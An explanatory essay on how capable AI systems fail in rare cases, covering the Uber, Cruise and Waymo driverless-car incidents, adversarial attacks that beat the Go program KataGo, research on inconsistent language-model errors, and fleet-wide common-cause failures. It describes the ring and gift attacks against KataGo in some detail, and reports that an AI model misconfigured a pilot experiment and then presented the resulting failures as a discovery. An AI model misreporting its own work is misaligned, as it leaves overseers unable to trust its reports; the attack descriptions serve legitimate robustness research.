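At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, some way from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the Volvo with a driving system that was still in development, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

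| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
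| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the system reported no faults. But its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", its label for unknown objects.

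Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate which way she was moving, so it treated her as stationary. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. If it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted a path across the road. The missing category and the discarded history together caused the failure.

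The car had enough room to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the car would travel roughly 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, a total of 42 metres. It was still about 50 metres away when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, so it could have stopped within Uber's limits if the software had predicted then that the bicycle was crossing the road.

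By the time the software placed the pedestrian fully in the car's path, she was about 22 metres away. To avoid her, the car needed to brake harder than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. The system didn't alert the operator that the delay had begun.

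The car lost less than 3 mph during that second, because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. It then sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision it couldn't avoid.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's modifications switched them off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them, its emergency braking prevented the collision. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

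The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. People who supervise automation often stop paying attention, and Uber had done little to prevent this. It recorded its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan.

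The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's unsafe crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The finding is reasonable, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. But Uber knew that an experimental system would make mistakes, and it relied almost entirely on one person's attention to protect against them.

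The crash can be explained without giving the car a motive. Its software treated Herzberg as something standing still or moving along the next lane, and planned to drive past her. The plan would have been safe if either description had been correct. Uber's engineers later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

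### The wrong fallback: Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

A fallback is what a system does when a problem stops it from operating normally. For a driverless car, this often means pulling over, since a car stranded in traffic may cause another crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road because its software started to pull the car over at the wrong time.

The woman had crossed against the pedestrian signal and stopped in front of a Nissan, whose driver hit her at about 22 mph and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the taxi, which had no one inside. The taxi's software sent a brake command a quarter of a second before the taxi reached her, and the taxi was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her, then moved forward again almost immediately,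 dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find out why. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It traced the second movement to these steps:

1. The taxi detected a collision, and its software checked where it had last tracked the object it had hit.
2. The lidar sensors could see almost nothing of the woman at that moment except a raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.
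3. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.
4. For a side impact, it chose to pull over to the outermost lane. If it had recorded a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop.
5. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrongly labelled, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

If the software had correctly located the impact, or the map had been right, the taxi would apparently have stayed where it was. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't track them after the impact. The taxi eventually stopped because her body interfered with its wheels, and the resulting difference in wheel speeds triggered a response meant for mechanical problems. Without that response, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

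The software had recorded something close to a minor knock to the side, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. It followed the procedure for that event, so its behaviour can be explained without any wish to harm the woman. The procedure's designers had allowed the taxi to move after a collision without first checking that nobody was underneath. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote worker's permission to move, because it had just tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost her. Instead, it waited about a twentieth of a second, and it was already pulling over when remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds.

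Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman, relying on details from the same investigation, writes that the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead, and the taxi was doing 18.4 mph. A car braking at 0.9 times the force of gravity needs a little under four metres to stop from that speed, which leaves only about a third of a second for the software and the brakes to respond. Koopman's claim is still plausible for a machine that can react faster than a person.

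Koopman also criticises the taxi for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived, but he considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's rules on pedestrians in crosswalks. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit her, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. It didn't account for that possibility, so it took no precaution against what might follow. Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track someone through such an impact, but a human driver who saw it might still have braked.

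Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the updated collision-detection software would have kept the taxi stationary in the same circumstances.

The company's managers handled the aftermath badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day, but those at the meetings didn't mention it. They relied on a video to show it, and poor internet connections interfered with several of the showings. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that employees had meant to mislead anyone. Cruise later admitted giving a false record to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and agreed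 to pay $500,000 (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Human motives mattered here, as senior executives had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) records five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the vehicle had taken action to avoid the pedestrian. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed the investigation.

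### An incomplete rule: Waymo and school buses, 2025–26

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped, because children may be getting on or off. In autumn 2025, some driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, slowed or stopped for these buses but then drove past too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

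The rule against blocking buses lacked an exception for when everyone must stop for a bus. Waymo's filing does not specify how much of the behaviour engineers had written and how much the software had learned. In either case the car needed no motive to make the error, and the rule that led to it was meant to benefit other people, like Cruise's rule about pulling over. Tests of the older feature alone would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when that feature ran with the new predictions near a stopped school bus.

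Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the problem.

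These passes were errors that created a hazard but caused no injury. Waymo points out that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people were still working during the passes. Those systems would have lowered the risk to a child who stepped into the road, but a bus can hide a child until very late. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a separate investigation of a collision, records one injury.

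Regulators and schools were already pressing Waymo before the recall. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Officials in Austin counted 19 illegal school bus passings, and Waymo received a request to stop operating when pupils usually travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. The Austin school district said violations continued despite the software updates, with five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

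According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

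The software had correctly stopped the car, and the remote worker who was supposed to prevent a mistake gave a wrong answer. But Waymo's designers had chosen to let that answer release the car while the bus's signals were still active. They could have required the car to stay put until its sensor readings matched the worker's answer, though this would sometimes have left it stuck behind a parked bus.

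On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency says most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, and it wants to know what caused them.

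The fix may still have had some effect. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation, while almost a year passed between the end of the installation and the query, so the later total could be higher even if the cars passed buses less often. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes, such as a wrong answer from a remote worker. But Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses after the company had installed the fix in every affected vehicle.

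Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This may reflect a real improvement, but citations undercount violations because someone has to see or film a violation before a citation is issued. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of that period.

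## Why can a system with superhuman skill still fail badly?

A driverless taxi may handle thousands of junctions well and still drive past a school bus that is letting children off. Chess ratings, exam scores and accident rates measure average performance, which counts each situation in proportion to how often it occurs. Because rare situations have little effect on the average, a system can score very well and still perform very badly in its worst case, the situation that suits it least.

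Imagine software that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and 1 in 100 in falling snow. In a city where only one encounter in a thousand happens in snow, its average miss rate is:

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

The overall miss rate is about 1 in 9,100, which is close to the dry-weather rate even though the software is a hundred times worse in snow. The average also gives the developers little reason to work on snow. Halving the misses in dry weather would improve the overall rate to about 1 in 16,700, while making the software as good in snow as in dry weather would improve it only to 1 in 10,000. Training a neural network has a similar bias towards common cases, because it normally adjusts the network to reduce the average error over its training examples.

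Now suppose the company takes the same cars to a city where a fifth of encounters happen in snow. The average miss rate becomes 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 1 in 480. That is 19 times worse, although the software is the same. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training or testing and those it meets in use. In a real city the shift would probably be larger than in this invented example, because snow also hides lane markings, lengthens stopping distances and forces people off blocked pavements into the road.

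On a street, a parked van can hide a child and other drivers break the rules. A driving simulator contains only what its builders thought to put in. Board games such as chess and Go leave much less room for such surprises, because the rules are fixed and nothing on the board is hidden. A program can play millions of practice games against itself under exactly the conditions of a real game, and the result shows clearly who won. A superhuman Go program therefore ought to be a good candidate for a machine with no serious weaknesses.

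### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers set out to beat it. It learned mostly by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead from the promising moves. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it looks ahead.

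In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It could query KataGo's network about any position, but it could not read or alter the numbers inside. A program that trains by self-play predicts its opponent's replies by working out what it would play itself, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict them. It learned only from its own moves. Because it started with random settings and would have lost every game, the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more deeply.

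The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. They then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Using about 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, they trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this one found a weakness in how KataGo plays.

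The new adversary makes a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has plenty of chances to save its stones but doesn't use them, and it loses the whole ring at once. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

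At 4,096 visits a move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits a move and 72 per cent of another 50 at ten million. A move at ten million visits takes more than an hour on an expensive home computer.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo only by steering the game to the one kind of position that KataGo evaluates wrongly. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy to win more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players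 have since used the strategy against several more superhuman programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for about three years. That should worry anyone who relies on long experience to find a machine's faults. Normal games rarely produce the rings that expose the weakness, so people learned very little from normal use about how KataGo would handle them.

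The win rates against KataGo don't predict accident rates, because an opponent forced KataGo into its worst case in game after game, while very few people are trying to make driverless cars crash. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or autonomous vehicles "could have dire consequences", but they tested neither. Still, traffic can produce a difficult scene by chance. Elaine Herzberg wasn't trying to confuse Uber's software when she wheeled a bicycle across the road, and an attentive human driver would easily have recognised what she was doing.

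### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never beat it. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary soon won nearly half its games with a slightly different ring.

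Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had practised on many more ring positions. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender trained against it. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the fault lay in the type that KataGo and its rivals use. New or retrained attackers beat all three:

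| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo copy after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

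Nearly all of these attacks are variations on the ring. A network trained against one shape of ring can still misjudge another, whereas a person who understands the trick can defend against every version. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. Its line of play depends on capturing one stone back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture, even though KataGo trained under that rule. The gift attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

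The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker of the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. One new attacker beat the nine-round copy in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training against a known attack takes relatively little computing power, but finding attacks that nobody knows yet is difficult, and in the nine-round experiment that search took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

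The newest version tested dates from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a successful defence since. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against its own style may never have to learn about positions that style avoids. They suggest training against a variety of opponents.

They also argue that if a hugely superhuman program can't be made reliable in a game as orderly as Go, open-ended tasks will probably be harder. A reasonable objection is that a car can often slow down when its software is unsure, while a Go program has to move even when it is in trouble. But slowing down depends on the software detecting that it is unsure. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent while it was losing, and this safeguard would not slow a car whose software had the same fault.

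### Consistent and inconsistent errors

KataGo goes wrong in much the same way whenever someone builds the right kind of ring. Other systems give a different wrong answer each time. Statisticians separate the two patterns by dividing error into bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two cars each try four times to stop at a line. Car A stops 2 metres past it every time. Car B alternates between stopping 2 metres past it and 2 metres short. The average squared miss is 4 for both. Bias is the distance from the line to a car's average stopping point, and variance is the average squared distance of its stops from that point. Car A therefore has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, while car B has no bias and a variance of 4. An engineer can correct car A by making it brake 2 metres earlier, but no fixed adjustment will correct car B, because its average stopping point is already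 at the line.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how language models fail. They measured the share of error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". This share would be 0 for car A and 1 for car B. A car that alternated between stopping 3 metres past the line and 1 metre short of it would have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence would be 0.8.

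The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese family of models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about how an AI system should behave. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task to see whether a model repeated its mistakes. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

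In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models spend longer on hard questions, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. On the same question, the longer half of a model's attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but noticeably less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the link between long reasoning and inconsistent answers. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any answer. The link would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This explanation weakens the claim that long reasoning itself causes inconsistency, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know how predictable the errors on a long task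 will be.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or slightly more inconsistent on the hardest ones. The researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In the experiment with small models, increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance, so the larger models learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

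Averaging several independent answers to the same question helps because it divides the variance by the number of answers. If car B could average four attempts, its variance would drop from 4 to 1. Averaging would not help car A. It also has limited use for physical actions, since a car can compare several plans before it brakes but can't undo a collision and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that a system can still consistently pursue a bad objective if its designers trained it to.

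The forecast goes well beyond the evidence. The experiments tested language models from summer 2025 on benchmarks and coding tasks, where there is a right answer to measure against, and involved no vehicles or industrial machinery. A car's software makes a stream of quick decisions from fresh sensor readings rather than writing out a long chain of reasoning, so the finding about length may not apply to it.

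In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong contributor RobertM (2026) objected to the word "incoherence". The score measures only the share of error that comes from inconsistency, so a model that almost never errs can still score close to 1, and a broken program that always gives the same answer scores 0. He also thought that the results on model size tended to go against the paper's emphasis, and that such experiments couldn't support conclusions about superintelligent machines. He accepted that the paper could honestly have reported its finding about task length.

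Two of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post. One agreed that "coherence" had confused people, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and said some of the writing had overstated what the work meant for alignment. The other apologised for a hasty blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He called the link between task length and inconsistency "extremely robust" and pointed out that more intelligent systems made less consistent errors in two of the three main comparisons. But one of those two was a survey of people's opinions, which is weak support.

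RobertM also argues that a system can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability, not because it pursues the wrong goal. The paper associates consistent errors (bias) with unintended goals and inconsistent errors (variance) with industrial accidents, but KataGo's blind spot is almost pure bias and involves no unintended goal. Uber's software had no way to predict a jaywalker's path, so it would probably have failed again in the same situation. Accidents can therefore come from either kind of error. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that even the inconsistent errors have several causes that need different remedies.

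### Will more capable systems stop failing like this?

AI systems are improving very fast, and some of today's failures will soon be gone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best AI models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. KataGo loses less often when it searches more, and larger language models make fewer mistakes.

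Even the strongest AI models have uneven skills. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a second round the following month included newer models, including the top two on Epoch's general index of AI ability, but none of the six met the standard for employees.

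In the October test, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models. Yet the same system had set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A careful research assistant would have checked the setting first, which requires no advanced mathematics.

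These results do not prove that the failures are permanent. Epoch's tasks measure usual quality rather than worst cases, and a model that scores 65 per cent this year may well pass next year. KataGo is better evidence on the worst case because it was far beyond human ability throughout. Extra skill and extra search made its failures rarer or harder to provoke, but neither they nor several deliberate attempts at repair removed them. Much more training against attacks might remove them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Developers would have to work on worst-case performance separately, since a rising average doesn't guarantee it.

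Hong and colleagues expect people to hand a task over to AI once it does the task to a human standard. Epoch has removed making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the group now partly automates that step. This reliability is good enough for charts because someone can look at a bad one and ask for another. But a driverless car has nobody inside to check its decisions, and it may have less than a second to correct a wrong one.

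## How do error rates, fleet size and shared software add up to risk?

A motorist could drive for a lifetime without meeting a fault that appears once in a million miles. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than two days, so it would meet the same fault several times a week. A simple estimate of the resulting harm multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = distance driven × errors per mile × chance that an error causes harm × severity

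The result is an average over many years, and any single year may be better or worse.

In March 2026, Waymo (2026) put its driving at over 4 million miles a week, which comes to at least 208 million a year. The other figures here are assumptions. Suppose the software makes one serious error every 100,000 miles, one serious error in 1,000 injures someone, and one injury in 20 is fatal. The fleet then makes 2,080 serious errors a year, which cause about two injuries a year and a death roughly every ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these averages:

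| Change | Serious errors a year | Injuries a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,080 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| The fleet drives ten times as far | 20,800 | 21 | 1.0 |
| One serious error per million miles | 208 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| One serious error in 100 injures someone | 2,080 | 21 | 1.0 |
| One injury in five is fatal | 2,080 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

If a fleet's software makes a tenth as many errors per mile but the fleet drives ten times as far, the total number of errors stays the same. A company can therefore truthfully report fewer errors per mile every year while its cars injure more people in total. That isn't necessarily bad for the public, because people would have driven many of those miles themselves and injured others too.

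Speed affects more than one of the four factors that the formula treats as separate. A faster car has less time to recover from an error and hits harder if it doesn't recover. The chance of harm also varies with the situation. For example, passing a stopped school bus is much more dangerous when children are crossing than when the bus is empty.

### One fault in every car

The formula also leaves out whether failures happen one at a time or together. In a common-cause failure, many units fail together because they share the same software, data or supplier.

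Take a fleet of 3,000 cars, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, three cars fail each day. If the cars fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day departs from the average, is:

√(3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1.7

About one day in 20 passes without a failure, and ten or more cars fail on only about one day in 900.

Now suppose every failure comes from a single shared fault, such as the loss of a server that all the cars need. On 999 days out of 1,000 no cars stop, and on the remaining day all 3,000 do. The average is still three stopped cars a day, but the standard deviation is 3,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 95.

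Real fleets fall between these cases, and even a small proportion of shared faults greatly increases the variation. If 1 per cent of each car's chance of failure comes from a shared fault, the standard deviation rises from 1.7 to about 9.6, although the whole fleet stops only about once every 270 years. At 10 per cent, the standard deviation is about 30 and the whole fleet stops about once every 27 years.

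A recovery crew that can move ten cars a day would nearly always cope with independent failures, but it would be almost useless if the whole fleet stopped at once. The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because traffic can go round one taxi but a hundred can close a road to ambulances. Human drivers sometimes also fail together, in fog or on black ice, but they don't all depend on the same server.

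### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., they began sending requests to remote workers much faster than usual. The workers fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

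A queue like this can grow quickly. If remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, nobody waits long. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. These numbers are invented because, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo's representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote workers the company has for each car.

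Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops. SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. It also records 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one at the substation where the power cut began.

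Most of the cars' individual decisions were sound. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waiting for confirmation is cautious when a single car does it, but Waymo had introduced this step early in its deployment and hadn't yet adapted it to a much larger fleet. The cars relied on the same limited group of people to answer their requests, and the power cut made many cars need an answer at the same time.

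The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if the company manages each car as though it were independent. He also raises the worse possibility that a power cut takes down the wireless network and the cars can't reach a remote worker at all.

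Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes deal with power cuts, but other conditions can also affect many cars at once. In July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco held Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

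### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars, Reuters (2026) reported.

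In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger describes how their taxi turned a corner and stopped. Its screen showed a message that help would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger called customer service, opened the door and walked away. Police said that nobody was hurt. A column on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road.

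Baidu had still not published the cause when FintecDaily reported in September that the company's taxis were running again in some outlying districts. According to TechNode (2026), analysts suspected a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud servers or a software flaw, either of which could have triggered a "safe stop". The 凤凰网科技 column states the lost connection as fact, but no official finding seems to support it yet. If the column is right, each car stopped as its designers intended. Stopping may be reasonable for one car, but about a hundred cars stopping on the same evening, some of them on ring roads, created a new hazard.

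Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars after the incident, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that they had resumed by late July. In June, a drafting group finished a proposed national standard that would require a car's onboard system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance.

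### What an update can do

Shared software can also make cars across a fleet repeat the same driving mistake while they keep running. One software release put Waymo's school-bus fault in 3,067 cars. In May 2026 the company recalled 3,791 driving systems that might slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA (2026). Two months later it recalled 3,871 more because they might enter motorway construction zones at speed.

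NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows how such a fault appears. On 19 April, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Bad road markings might lead seven human drivers to do that on the same day, but seven cars with the same software may do it because of a single mistake in recognising the zone or in weighing it against other hazards.

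When cars share software, one update can also correct a fault in all of them. Waymo restricted motorway driving after the Bay Area incidents and installed new software in every affected car between 16 and 29 June. Its earlier school-bus fix took 12 days to install. Nobody could retrain 3,871 human drivers that fast, or be sure that they would all apply the lesson.

A fast correction doesn't help if it is incomplete, as with the school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin's count of illegal passings had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Waymo, however, told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

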